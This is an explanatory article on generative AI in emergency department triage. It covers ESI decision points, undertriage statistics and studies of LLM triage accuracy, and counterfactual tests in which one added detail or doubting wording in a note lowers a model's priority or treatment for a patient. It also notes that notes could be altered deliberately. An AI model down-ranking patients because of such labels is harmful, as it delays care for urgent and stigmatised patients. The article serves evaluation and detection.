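# Generative AI in emergency triage: how wrong or altered text can delay urgent patients, and how to catch it

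## How emergency triage works and where generated text enters it

Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care. In an emergency department, a nurse usually does it within minutes of a patient's arrival. The nurse assigns an acuity level, a number or colour that shows how urgent the case is and roughly determines the patient's place in the queue for a doctor. American emergency departments received more than 143 million visits in 2018, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). When more patients arrive than the beds and staff can take, triage determines which of them have to wait.

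Hospitals and researchers have begun to use large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, in emergency care. An LLM is trained on text and generates new text in response to what it is given. It can turn a recorded conversation into a clinical note, condense a long medical record into a paragraph, or suggest an acuity level. Nurses and doctors may act on this text, and if it is wrong, a critically ill patient can be left in the waiting room.

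### The decision at the triage desk

The nurse has very little time. *The Diagnostic Evaluation of the SINEH Cardiopulmonary Triage Scale* compared two triage scales in 145 patients with chest pain or breathlessness, and triage took 2.4 minutes on average and never more than five. Blood tests and scans come later, so the nurse has only the patient's own account, appearance (skin colour, sweating, effort of breathing) and vital signs, and whatever a quick look at the hospital record turns up.

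Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which 1 is the most urgent and 5 the least. The association's handbook gives the share as 94%, while *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) gives it as over 70%. The nurse works through up to four decision points in a fixed order.

At decision point A, the nurse asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, a shock to the heart, or emergency drugs. If so, the patient is level 1.

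Decision point B assesses risk. A patient is level 2 if the situation is dangerous or likely to become so, if confusion or drowsiness is new, or if pain or distress is severe. Signs of a stroke qualify, as does a fever in someone on chemotherapy. This step depends heavily on judgement, and the handbook cites research that found nurses were about 43% accurate at it.

The nurse reaches decision point C only if the answers at A and B are both "no", and then predicts how many types of resource the patient will need. Needing none means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more means level 3. A blood count and a urine test count as one resource because both are laboratory work, while a blood count and a chest X-ray count as two. Tablets and crutches do not count as resources.

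At decision point D, the nurse checks the patient's vital signs. For an adult, the limits are a heart rate above 100 beats a minute, a respiratory rate above 20 breaths a minute, and an oxygen saturation (the share of the blood's haemoglobin that carries oxygen) below 92%. The Emergency Nurses Association's *List of updates to ESI Handbook* (2025) lists no change to these adult limits. If a reading is outside them, the nurse must reconsider the triage level, but the level does not rise automatically. Normal readings can also mislead, because beta blockers, a common class of heart drug, keep the pulse down in people who are seriously ill.

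The Manchester Triage System, widely used in Europe, has five colour-coded levels, and the nurse assigns one by following a flowchart for the patient's complaint (Boğa, 2026, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*). Unlike the ESI, it includes target times for seeing a doctor.

### Two patients

Two invented patients will serve as examples from here on.

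Patient A is a 61-year-old woman with diabetes. She has had an ache in her jaw, nausea and sweating for 40 minutes. Her vital signs are normal, but she is level 2 because she could be having a heart attack. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that cardiac patients may have fatigue, nausea or weakness instead of the classic chest pain, and asks nurses to pay close attention to women.

Patient B is a 34-year-old man with asthma. His respiratory rate is 28, his oxygen saturation is 91%, and he speaks in short phrases. He is also level 2, because he is getting enough air for now but could deteriorate fast. If his saturation fell below 90% while he was struggling this much to breathe, he would match one of the handbook's examples of level 1.

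Suppose a nurse misses the danger in both patients at decision point B. Patient A will need an electrocardiogram and blood tests, which count as two resources and put her at level 3. Her vital signs are normal at decision point D, so they give the nurse no reason to reconsider. Patient B will probably need nebulised medicine and a chest X-ray, which also put him at level 3, but his breathing rate and oxygen saturation are both outside the limits, so the nurse has to reconsider. The only evidence of Patient A's urgency is in the words of the note, so if those words are lost, the nurse can't detect it from her vital signs.

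### Undertriage and overtriage

Undertriage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the condition warrants, and overtriage means giving a more urgent one. Measuring either is difficult because somebody has to decide afterwards what the right level was. Grossmann, Zumbrunn and colleagues (2014), in *Undertriage in Older Emergency Department Patients*, asked two triage experts to agree on a level in retrospect and compared the nurse's level with theirs. Sax and colleagues instead used what happened to the patient after triage. They counted a level-3 patient as undertriaged if the patient went on to need a critical intervention, such as a ventilator or certain emergency drugs.

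They applied this to 5.3 million adult visits at 21 Californian hospitals between 2016 and 2020, all triaged with version 4 of the ESI. Undertriage occurred in 3.3% of visits and overtriage in 28.9%. Nurses placed 61% of all patients at level 3. The scale's sensitivity for critically ill patients was 66%, so it missed about a third of them. These rates include some patients whose deterioration nobody could have foreseen at triage, since the comparison uses information that the nurse did not have.

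Some of it looks avoidable, though. In 24,181 visits, a level-3 patient later received one of the urgent drugs on the researchers' second-tier list. In about half of those visits the drug was concentrated dextrose, the treatment for dangerously low blood sugar. More than half of the patients given dextrose were taking insulin or a sulfonylurea, diabetes medicines that can cause low blood sugar. The pharmacy data already listed these medicines, which is a fair argument for software that brings the record to the nurse's attention.

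Measured triage error rates depend heavily on the standard used to judge them. In the 145-patient comparison, which used admission to a critical care unit as the standard, the ESI's overtriage rate was 65.5%. A hospital comparing a new system's error rate with its nurses' has to measure both the same way.

Undertriage delays the patient's care, and Sax and colleagues link it to more illness and more deaths. Overtriage uses up beds, staff and tests, and adds to crowding. Aaron Lai and Li-Lin Liang, in INFORMS's *Digital First Responder* (2026), call the two harms asymmetric: an underestimate of risk can be fatal, while an overestimate may mean only some additional tests. That is right for the individual patient, but it leaves out how overtriage affects everyone else in the waiting room.

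### From speech to queue

The information a patient gives may change form several times before the patient is assigned a place in the queue. A department may use an LLM at all, some or none of these steps.

| Step | What an LLM may write | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken history | Questions to the patient, where a voice agent takes the history | The patient |
| Transcript | A cleaned-up text of the conversation | Mostly the software that drafts the note; the nurse, if there is time |
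| Drafted note | The triage note | The triage nurse, then the doctor |
| Record summary | A paragraph on past illness, medicines and earlier visits | The triage nurse, then the doctor |
| Suggested level | A level, usually with reasons | The triage nurse |
| Nurse's decision | At most, wording for the nurse's reasons | The charge nurse and the doctors |
| Reassessment | An updated note or a new suggested level | Whoever checks on waiting patients |

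Patient A describes her jaw symptoms, nausea and sweating. An ambient scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the clinical note, transcribes her speech and condenses the transcript into a few lines. The nurse was in the room and can compare those lines with what the patient said, but a doctor who opens the note later cannot.

Her diabetes may also reach the nurse through the record summary. Lai and Liang give the example of a 69-year-old man who takes the blood thinner warfarin and has a small cut on his head. He is walking about and only mildly dizzy, but he may be bleeding inside his skull. He gets a scan if the summary mentions the warfarin, but without it his injury looks minor. Leaving out the warfarin is an omission, meaning that a clinically relevant fact in the source is absent from the generated text, and a nurse with two minutes is unlikely to search the full record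 for it.

If an LLM then suggests a triage level, it works from the text of the note and summary, and perhaps the vital signs. It cannot see that the patient's skin is grey. An error in the note therefore passes into the suggestion, and the nurse may find that the two agree only because the suggestion was derived from the note.

The nurse still sets the triage level, but software and colleagues can both put pressure on that decision. Colleagues may press the nurse to downgrade a patient because the department is full, which the Emergency Nurses Association describes as dangerous and not uncommon.

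Until a doctor or other provider has assessed the patient, the nurse can still revise the triage level if someone notices that the patient's condition has changed. The nurse must document the change, the reason and the action taken. *Surveillance of Patients in the Waiting Area* describes a pilot of waiting-area monitoring whose first phase covered patients at levels 2 and 3 with problems such as chest pain or shortness of breath.

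### Risk scores, language models and what is in use

Much of what is called AI triage involves no LLM. Older systems are statistical models that take a fixed set of fields and return a probability. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, chief complaint (the short reason for the visit) and active medical problems. It estimates the chance of three outcomes: critical care or death in hospital, emergency surgery, and admission. If either of the first two is probable enough, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise, it uses the chance of admission to choose a level from 3 to 5. Within seconds, the nurse sees the recommendation with an explanation in ordinary language, and can overrule it. The explanation comes from Shapley values, a way of dividing a prediction among its inputs, so readable sentences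 on a screen don't prove that a tool uses an LLM.

The distinction changes what a hospital has to test. Any word in the triage note may affect an LLM's output, whereas the older kind of model does not use the note at all. But the older model does use the chief complaint and active problems, so if an LLM drafts those entries, its mistakes will also reach the risk score.

The older kind of tool has the clearest record of live use. Between May 2021 and April 2023, three emergency departments in one American health system phased in the tool that Levin and colleagues describe. Afterwards, the share of visits at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9% to 35.4%, and the median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) summarises the clinical study, in which nurses using the tool more accurately identified patients who needed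 critical care. The economic analysis compares periods before and after the change, so other causes may have contributed, and four of its eight authors list an affiliation with a diagnostics company. Another hospital uses a machine-learning score to predict which patients need a bed and which can be treated in a chair. HealthDay's *Protocol IDs Patients Who Can Be Treated While Seated in the ED* (2026) reports a saving of 11 minutes a visit.

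In October 2024 nurses at a hospital in Istanbul triaged 6,000 patients with Infermedica, a program that matches symptoms against a medical knowledge base, and 12,000 more with the ESI or the Manchester system. Boğa reports fewer deaths and complications with Infermedica than with Manchester but says the study could not firmly establish the cause. The study also excluded patients who had unstable vital signs or needed immediate lifesaving treatment, so it provides little evidence of how the software handles the sickest arrivals.

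In October 2026, Ashour and El-Banna reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*. They found that the AI models ranked adults well by risk, but they did not accept this as proof that the models improve decisions at the thresholds that matter in practice, improve outcomes, or are ready for routine use.

LLMs arrived more recently. *Faster and more efficient*, in the Otago Daily Times, reports that every emergency department in New Zealand has access to an AI scribe that records consultations and drafts notes, referral letters and follow-up summaries. This does not show that triage nurses use it at the desk. Outside emergency care, *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line* (Hughes, December 2026) reported that a North Carolina cancer centre was extending an AI voice agent to all eight of its sites.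 In an earlier pilot, the share of calls going directly to triage nurses had fallen by nearly two-thirds.

Published work on LLMs that judge urgency is more tentative. *Emergency Department Packed to the Gills* (Berthold, 2024) describes a test at the University of California, San Francisco, that drew on records of 251,000 past visits to compare a model's reading of the clinical notes with the ESI levels patients had received. Lai's prototype, from March 2026, suggested levels for 100 cases taken from an emergency medicine handbook. Neither project showed a suggestion to a nurse with a patient waiting. Some hospitals may already be doing this, but these two studies can't establish whether any are.

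### Why a queue is relative

An ESI level sets no time limit, and even level 2 does not guarantee a bed. In 2005, *Emergency Severity Index, Version 4*, by Gilboy, Tanabe and colleagues, defined a high-risk patient as one "you would put in your last open bed". Version 5 dropped this test because, the Emergency Nurses Association explains, nurses had gradually begun setting levels by the number of free beds. The association concedes that some level-2 patients will have to wait even though they should not.

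How long a patient waits depends on who else is there. Deprioritisation, meaning any change that makes a patient wait behind others with less urgent needs, can therefore happen in two ways.

Patient A's own level may fall. A drop of one level, from 2 to 3, can mean a much longer wait, because departments often send levels 4 and 5 to a fast-track area while level 3 waits for the ordinary service. Levin and colleagues note that level 3 patients typically wait longer. Someone with a sprained ankle may be on the way home before a doctor sees Patient A.

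A patient may also be delayed if her level stays the same while other patients' levels rise. For example, suppose ten patients are waiting, only A and B are at level 2, and the department sees patients within a level in order of arrival. A is first in line and B is second. An over-cautious system then raises four of the other eight patients to level 2. All four arrived before A and B, so A moves to fifth and B to sixth.

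Some of this comes from caution. Ashour and El-Banna modelled AI-assisted triage and projected that, per 10,000 visits, it might miss 12 to 38 fewer cases of critical illness but raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. These projections depend on assumed thresholds. The false alarms might delay nobody on a quiet night, but in a full department each one is a person who may be seen before Patient A. A reviewer who opened only her record would find no errors in it. To see the delay, the reviewer would need the whole waiting list, with each patient's triage level at the time.

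## How often models under-rate urgent patients

To detect altered triage text, a hospital has to know how often its system under-rates urgent patients when nobody has tampered with the text. If the system already places one urgent patient in ten too low, a tampered note that adds one more will look like an ordinary mistake. Researchers have run language models on tens of thousands of real triage records, but most report only how well the models agree with staff, and a model can agree well while still under-rating many urgent patients.

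### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two models, and 1,500 of its 10,000 visits are urgent (level 1 or 2). A model's sensitivity is the share of urgent patients it rates as urgent, and its specificity is the share of other patients it rates as not urgent.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 95% |
| Specificity | 95% | 85% |
| Urgent patients missed | 300 | 75 |
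| Other patients overtriaged | 425 | 1,275 |
| Accuracy | 92.75% | 86.5% |

Model 1 is more accurate, but it misses four times as many urgent patients. Accuracy counts every patient equally, and 85% of these patients aren't urgent, so a program that rated nobody as urgent would be 85% accurate. The figure mostly reflects how a model handles non-urgent patients.

Model 2 finds 225 more urgent patients than Model 1 but also overtriages 850 more non-urgent patients, nearly four for each extra urgent patient. Almost half of the 2,700 patients it rates as urgent are not, and in a full department they compete with Patient A for a bed. Model 2 is plainly better when there are beds to spare, but the choice is harder where level-2 patients already wait for hours.

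The undertriage rate also depends on the denominator. Model 1 missed 300 patients, which is 20% of the urgent patients but 3% of all visits, and either figure can appear in a paper as the undertriage rate.

Models 1 and 2 could be the same software with different cut-offs. A risk model gives each patient a probability, and the hospital chooses the cut-off above which a patient counts as urgent. Lowering the cut-off raises sensitivity and reduces specificity. The AUC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance across all cut-offs. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the predicted outcome received a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scores would give an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

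AI does well by this measure. Ashour and El-Banna pooled four studies of critical care or deterioration in adults and found an AUC of 0.874. In four studies that compared an AI-assisted model with an alternative, the AI always scored higher, by 0.065 to 0.120. The pooled studies differed a great deal, so the reviewers also estimated that a new study's result would probably fall between 0.803 and 0.922, and even a model at the bottom of that range would rank patients usefully.

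The review covers AI and machine-learning tools in general, so its result may not apply to LLMs. A hospital also can't work out from an AUC of 0.874 how many urgent patients a tool will miss at the cut-off the hospital chooses. If an LLM gives only a triage level, such as "3", there is no cut-off to adjust.

### Tests on hospital records

Early tests of LLMs were easier than triage. At the University of California, San Francisco, Christopher Williams and colleagues gave a model pairs of patient histories and asked which patient was more urgent. The model was right for 89% of 10,000 pairs, according to HealthDay's *Large Language Models May Aid Emergency Department Triage* (2024). On a sample of 500 pairs, it scored 88% and a physician scored 86%. Guessing would score 50%. The researchers drew equally on all ten possible pairings of ESI levels, so only one pair in ten required a choice between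 level 2 and level 3. A triage nurse has to choose a level for a single patient, with no second patient for comparison.

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) asked seven LLMs to assign ESI levels directly. They used 39,375 visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki between June 2024 and July 2025. Every model received the same prompt, with the patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs. The reference standard was the ESI level that one of 25 emergency physicians had assigned at the time.

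The main measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so confusing level 2 with level 3 counts a sixteenth as much as confusing level 1 with level 5. DeepSeek v3.1 scored highest at 0.467, followed by Gemini 2.5 at 0.465. GPT-5 in Instant mode scored 0.176. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.402 in the results table, but in the abstract its score is the same as DeepSeek's.

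DeepSeek matched the physician's triage level in 59.4% of cases and Gemini in 43.6%, although their kappas are almost identical. Neither exact agreement nor kappa shows how many urgent patients the models placed too low, and Nedos and colleagues give no undertriage rate. Kappa treats ratings that are too low and too high alike. It also counts a drop from level 2 to level 3 as the mildest kind of disagreement, even though Patient A can lose her place near the front of the queue because of it.

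On average, all seven models rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did, by between 0.15 and 0.74 of a level. That is somewhat reassuring, but an average can hide the errors that matter most. If a model raises 40 patients from level 4 to level 3 and lowers ten from level 2 to level 3, it overtriages on average but still sends ten urgent patients to the ordinary queue.

The researchers also asked each model whether the patient would need admission, and the results suggest that this is a real concern. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom the physicians admitted, even though its ESI levels leaned towards overtriage on average. Claude Sonnet 4 identified about three-quarters, with a specificity of about 76%. But when Claude had to choose where in the hospital to send patients, it did badly at identifying those who needed the shock room, where the sickest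 go. On a measure that combines missed patients with false alarms, it scored 0.185 out of 1 for shock room patients, against 0.872 for eye patients. Nedos and colleagues think incomplete records of vital signs and consciousness made the models perform worse in these severe cases.

The scores also leave out unusable answers, such as the name of a clinic that doesn't exist. These accounted for 2.1% of cases for GPT-5 in Thinking mode and 9.6% for DeepSeek, the model with the best agreement. In live use, those patients would still need a triage level.

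In a German preprint, *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) compared the triage levels assigned by the models with those assigned by specialised nurses. The sample was all 16,107 adults who walked into one university emergency department over five months. Agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. Only one set-up passed the usual threshold for substantial agreement, and it used a prompt that took the model through the decision step by step. Benning and colleagues conclude that this kind of prompt mattered more than the model's design or size, so a hospital learns little about how well a product triages from knowing only which model the vendor uses.

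The study's outcomes included undertriage, but the abstract gives no rate. The sample also leaves out patients who came by ambulance, as many of the sickest do.

Two of the German results matter for detecting interference. The models were overconfident, with an average gap between stated confidence and accuracy that ranged from about 10 to 36 percentage points. High stated confidence is therefore weak evidence that a triage level is correct. In reproducibility tests, the output also varied substantially in 23% of cases. If someone changes one word in a record and the suggested level changes, the word may not be the cause. The tester has to run the original record several times first to see how much the level varies without any edit.

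### When the history arrives piece by piece

Finished records make triage look easier than it is, because a nurse has already decided what to ask and write down. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLMs on triage as it unfolds. The six included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, which are newer than the models tested in Thessaloniki but not the newest now available. Real triage conversations are hard to obtain for privacy reasons, so the study used 425 conversations that LLMs had generated from real hospital records and 50 written by two experienced emergency clinicians.

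Each model had to assign an ESI level after the first four turns, which cover the chief complaint, and at four later points up to the end of the conversation. On the generated conversations, agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.316 to 0.473 after four turns and from 0.332 to 0.457 at the end, when the vital signs and history were available. The later turns barely helped, and agreement clearly fell for two of the models. When the models received the complete record instead, kappa ranged from 0.592 to 0.701. Kappa was higher on the clinicians' conversations than on the generated ones, at 0.481 to 0.629 by the end, but the later turns brought no clear improvement there either, and the margins of error are wide because there were 50 cases.

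The models seem to base the suggested level on the opening complaint. When the researchers deleted the first four turns, agreement usually fell and stayed lower, but deleting later stretches made almost no difference. Patient A might mention only an aching jaw in those first turns. If the sweating, nausea and diabetes come up later, they may have little effect on the suggested level.

Predictions clustered at levels 2 and 3, and every model under-rated level-1 patients at every point in the conversation. Some of the clustering may come from the prompt, which required the models to move a level-3 patient to level 2 whenever a vital sign was outside the limits. Under the ESI handbook, the nurse only has to reconsider the level. But that instruction can't explain why the models under-rated level-1 patients. The size of the error matters because a patient rated level 2 is still near the front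 of the queue, while one rated level 3 may not be.

Turning on the models' extended reasoning generally did not improve their agreement with the correct triage level. Taking a majority vote across models is also unlikely to help, because their ratings matched one another more closely than they matched the correct level, so the majority would often repeat a shared mistake.

Srirag and colleagues argue that the models find the important facts but fail to use them. Claude and GPT both picked out the same warning signs in the later turns, an average of 3.8 in each generated level-1 conversation. In the four open-weight models, the probability given to the correct level fell as the conversation went on. The argument fits these results well, but nobody has shown that one model both picks out the warning signs and gives the correct level a falling probability.

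The researchers also let models and three emergency clinicians decide when they had enough information. On 50 generated conversations, the clinicians waited longer than the models and had kappas between 0.887 and 0.943, while the best model reached 0.295. The clinicians were reading transcripts and had no waiting room to manage, so their scores don't show how nurses perform on a busy shift. Level-1 cases also made up a fifth of the generated conversations, compared with 0.6% of the Californian visits. For these reasons, none of the scores can serve as a department's expected error rate.

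*Performance of a Large Language Model on the Reasoning Tasks of a Physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides more favourable evidence. Srirag and colleagues cite it among evaluations that rely on completed records. It included 76 emergency patients, but it measured diagnosis, not priority. Diagnostic skill helps with triage, because recognising a possible heart attack in Patient A's symptoms is the hardest part of decision point B. But a model could list a heart attack among several possibilities and still suggest level 3. For Patient B, the diagnosis hardly matters, because his breathing makes him level 2 whatever the cause.

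### Who decides what the right level was

The Thessaloniki and German studies used the staff's own triage level as the correct answer, so they could not count staff errors. A model that spotted a sick patient whom the nurse had missed would be marked wrong for overtriage. Suppose nurses catch 66% of urgent patients, the sensitivity that Sax and colleagues measured for critical illness. In the 10,000 visits above, a model that gave every patient the same level as those nurses did would have a kappa of 1 but would miss 510 of the 1,500 urgent patients.

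A panel of experts can correct some of the nurses' mistakes, but it works from the same notes and never sees the patient. Later outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion of the notes, but treatment changes them. A patient who is correctly rated urgent, gets a bed quickly, responds well to treatment and goes home can look overtriaged.

Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*, judged largely the same patients by two standards, and their results show how much the choice of standard matters. They tested DeepSeek-V3 on 236 visits to a Hong Kong hospital, first alone and then with retrieval. In retrieval, software looks up relevant sections of the local triage guideline and similar past cases, then gives them to the model with the patient's note. Two senior nurses who didn't know the original triage level decided the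 correct one, and a third settled disagreements.

By the experts' standard, the model alone undertriaged four patients (1.7%), and the version with retrieval undertriaged three (1.3%). Retrieval reduced overtriage more, from 28.8% to 12.7%. These figures count only errors that moved a patient between three bands. The two most urgent of Hong Kong's five categories share a band, so a category 1 patient rated as category 2 isn't counted as undertriaged.

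Wong and Wong then looked at outcomes for the 226 patients with follow-up. By the study's definition, 130 of them had a severe course. The model with retrieval failed to rate six of these 130 (4.6%) as high-risk, while the nurses at the original visits missed 13 (10.0%). The system's undertriage rate is therefore 1.3% or 4.6%, depending on the standard and on whether the denominator is all patients or only the severe ones.

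This result is the best evidence in these studies that an LLM can outperform nurses at triage, but it depends on a difference of seven patients at one hospital. The model needed retrieval to outperform the nurses. On an index that weights errors by their likely harm, where lower is better, the model with retrieval scored 13.7 per 100 patients, the nurses 19.5, and the model without retrieval 20.3.

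Expert labels do not make up for an unsound test. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* (Lansiaux, 2026) compared three models over seven months at a hospital in Lille. Only 657 of 73,236 visits had usable recordings of the triage interview, all from a handful of volunteer nurses, and four of those patients were in the most urgent class. Three senior emergency physicians agreed on each patient's correct level on the six-level French scale. The best model combined FlauBERT, a French language model far smaller than those behind chatbots, with a conventional classifier. It matched the experts' exact level in 90.0% of cases, compared with 30.3% for the nurses. It undertriaged 4.6% of patients and identified 87.8% of the 90 urgent patients.

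Those results look much too good. Lansiaux trained the models on 526 cases and held back 131 to test them. The best model was right on every training case but only about half of the test cases, which suggests it had memorised the training cases. Lansiaux acknowledges severe overfitting. The published score of 90.0% is exactly what a model would get over all 657 cases if it were right on every training case and half of the test cases. The 90 urgent patients in the results are also all the urgent patients in the data set, whereas the test set, a fifth of the data, should contain only about 18. The 4.6% undertriage rate therefore seems to come mostly from patients the model had already seen.

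The nurses' score is doubtful as well. The results table implies that the nurses' ratings were more than one level away from the experts' in about 330 cases, but elsewhere the paper counts only 47 such cases. Lansiaux's comparison is weak evidence that the model beats nurses.

### How often nurses under-rate urgent patients

Nurses' undertriage rate depends just as much on which patients are counted. Sax and colleagues measured a rate of 3.3% for all visits but about a third for critically ill patients, who make up few of the visits. In the same study, 60.9% of patients who needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour of arrival had been placed below level 1 by nurses. Most of these were at level 2, but 14.1% of the whole group were at level 3 or lower.

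| Study | Who or what set the level | Standard | Patients counted | Undertriaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sax and colleagues | Nurses | Later outcomes | All adult visits | 3.3% |
| Sax and colleagues | Nurses | Later outcomes | Critically ill patients | 34% |
| Wong and Wong | Nurses | Later outcomes | Patients with a severe course | 10.0% |
| Wong and Wong | LLM with retrieval | Later outcomes | Patients with a severe course | 4.6% |
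| Wong and Wong | LLM with retrieval | Expert consensus | All patients | 1.3% |
| Wong and Wong | LLM alone | Expert consensus | All patients | 1.7% |
| Lansiaux | FlauBERT with a classifier | Expert consensus | All patients, apparently including training cases | 4.6% |

The LLM's 1.3% can't be compared directly with the nurses' 34%, because the two figures use different standards and denominators. Only Wong and Wong's outcome figures compare nurses with an LLM on the same patients in the same way. The nurses' figures of 10.0% in Hong Kong and 34% in California don't show that triage is better in Hong Kong, since more than half of the Hong Kong patients counted as severe and the Californian definition of critical illness was much narrower.

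A hospital can't assume that a published undertriage rate applies to its own nurses either, because rates varied threefold among the 21 Californian hospitals, even though all were in one health system and used the same scale. After adjustment for other differences, Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk of undertriage than White patients. If a model is scored on how well it matches nurses' triage levels, reproducing that gap raises its score.

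In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) studied undertriage and the care that followed in 5,929 people with one of three diagnoses: bleeding around the brain, a tear in the wall of the aorta, or a major heart attack of the type that shows clearly on an electrocardiogram. By the researchers' definition, nurses undertriaged 36.7% of these patients. They assigned level 3 or a less urgent level to 20.8% of all the patients and to 39.2% of those with bleeding around the brain.

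Undertriaged patients with a torn aorta waited 46 minutes for a doctor to order a scan, compared with 37 minutes for correctly triaged patients, and spent 359 minutes in the department instead of 295. For undertriaged patients with bleeding around the brain, doctors ordered the scan only 2.4 minutes later, but among patients who received blood-pressure medicine, the order for it took 118 minutes instead of 85.

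For heart attacks, undertriage changed the time to an electrocardiogram order by less than a minute. All the departments had a protocol under which triage nurses start the test quickly, and Sax and colleagues think this mattered more than the triage level. The same protocol could protect Patient A even at level 3, if someone suspects a heart problem. Chest pain is not among her first two recorded complaints, which was also true of about a fifth of the heart attack patients.

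## How small changes in a record alter a patient's priority

The error rates in the previous section come from unaltered records. To find out which words in a record affect a model's suggestion, researchers use a counterfactual test, in which they run a case twice with one detail changed and compare the outputs. The flip rate is the share of these tests in which the priority changes. Suppose someone adds to Patient A's note that she came to the department 17 times last year, and her suggested level drops from 2 to the less urgent 3. She is as ill as before, so the added line must have caused the drop, provided the model gives the same level every time it is run on the original note.

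Changes like this often happen without anyone meaning harm, because two clinicians rarely describe a patient in the same words. Someone could also make them deliberately to delay a patient.

### One added detail

Most counterfactual tests can show that a model's answer changed, but not whether it got worse. In a 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas avoided this problem by using patients whose outcomes they already knew.

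UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes a test of three open-source LLMs on records from emergency departments at Stanford Medicine in California and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Massachusetts. The researchers paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival, but only one patient in each pair later deteriorated. The models had to predict which patient was more likely to deteriorate and should go first. Given only neutral clinical information, all three picked the right patient at rates well above chance.

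The researchers then added a single detail to the summary of the patient who got worse, and checked whether the model switched to the other patient. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that they ran 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department did harm with every model and at both hospitals, making the model switch in up to 9.4% of comparisons. For a psychiatric history, the highest figure was 9.5%.

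The models' response could be defended, because frequent visits may be real evidence of low risk. A patient who has gone home safely after 16 visits may well go home safely after the 17th. The study can't settle this, because the researchers added the detail to the records of patients they knew would deteriorate, whether or not it was true. The study measured how far one line can outweigh the clinical evidence. That effect is still worrying, since some frequent visitors do arrive with a heart attack.

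Adding the patient's race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harmful shift across the models tested. However, results varied a lot between models, so this finding doesn't rule out a harmful shift in any particular one.

Alexander does not report how often a model switched when the record was unchanged, so some of the 9.4% could be ordinary variation between runs. That variation is unlikely to explain all of it, because it should affect neutral and stigmatising versions of the same kind of detail about equally. When the researchers compared the two, the stigmatising version did more harm in every case, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

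### From a flip to a wait

The 9.4% flip rate comes from pairs of patients who looked alike on arrival. The researchers chose them that way, so the decisions were close. Most comparisons in a waiting room are easier. A frequent-visitor label is unlikely to put Patient A behind a man with a sprained ankle, and a hospital can't use the 9.4% figure to estimate how often that would happen. The figure also doesn't measure how much longer frequent visitors wait.

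Suppose Patient A is waiting with five other people who look about as ill as she does, and software ranks them by comparing two at a time. If the label turns 9.4% of her comparisons from wins into losses, she drops about half a place on average (5 × 0.094 = 0.47). But the effect may be uneven. One woman might drop five places while nine women like her drop none, and the average would be nearly the same.

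The time lost also depends on how fast the queue moves. Losing one place may add five minutes to a patient's wait in the morning and an hour at midnight. If the department sorts patients by ESI level and then by arrival, a model that rates Patient A as slightly less urgent delays her only if the change moves her to a less urgent level.

### Doubt and blame in the notes

The neutral and stigmatising wordings in the UT Southwestern study differ in content as well as tone. "Opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" describes a patient in treatment, while "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today" describes one who injected heroin that day and faces the risks of recent injection. A doctor would want to know which was true, so part of the difference in results between the two wordings may come from the facts rather than the tone.

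For *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), clinical experts wrote a neutral case for each of four conditions that attract stigma: sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. They then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with versions that doubted, blamed or demeaned the patient. They kept the objective findings, including vital signs and laboratory results, the same. For example, a man who still has 10/10 pain in the neutral note "is insisting" on it in the doubting version.

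Nine LLMs, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose a treatment from four options. The researchers scored the most dismissive option 0, the two intermediate options 50 each and the most comprehensive 100. For sickle cell pain, the options ran from an injection of ketorolac, an anti-inflammatory, to 4 mg of hydromorphone, a strong opioid. Each model answered 1,920 queries per condition because the researchers also varied the patient's name, age and other personal details.

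All nine models moved towards less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatising language. A single sentence was enough to change decisions, and the effect grew as the researchers added more. Increasing the models' reasoning partly reduced the effect. Asking each model to rewrite the note neutrally before deciding helped less, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that the models struggle to identify the language that influences them.

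The outcome measured was treatment, so these results don't show that anyone would be given a less urgent triage level. That is plausible, though, because severe pain can make a patient level 2. If a scribe changes "he has 10/10 pain" to "he claims 10/10 pain", an LLM that suggests triage levels may give less weight to the one fact that made the patient urgent.

### Instability and directional shift

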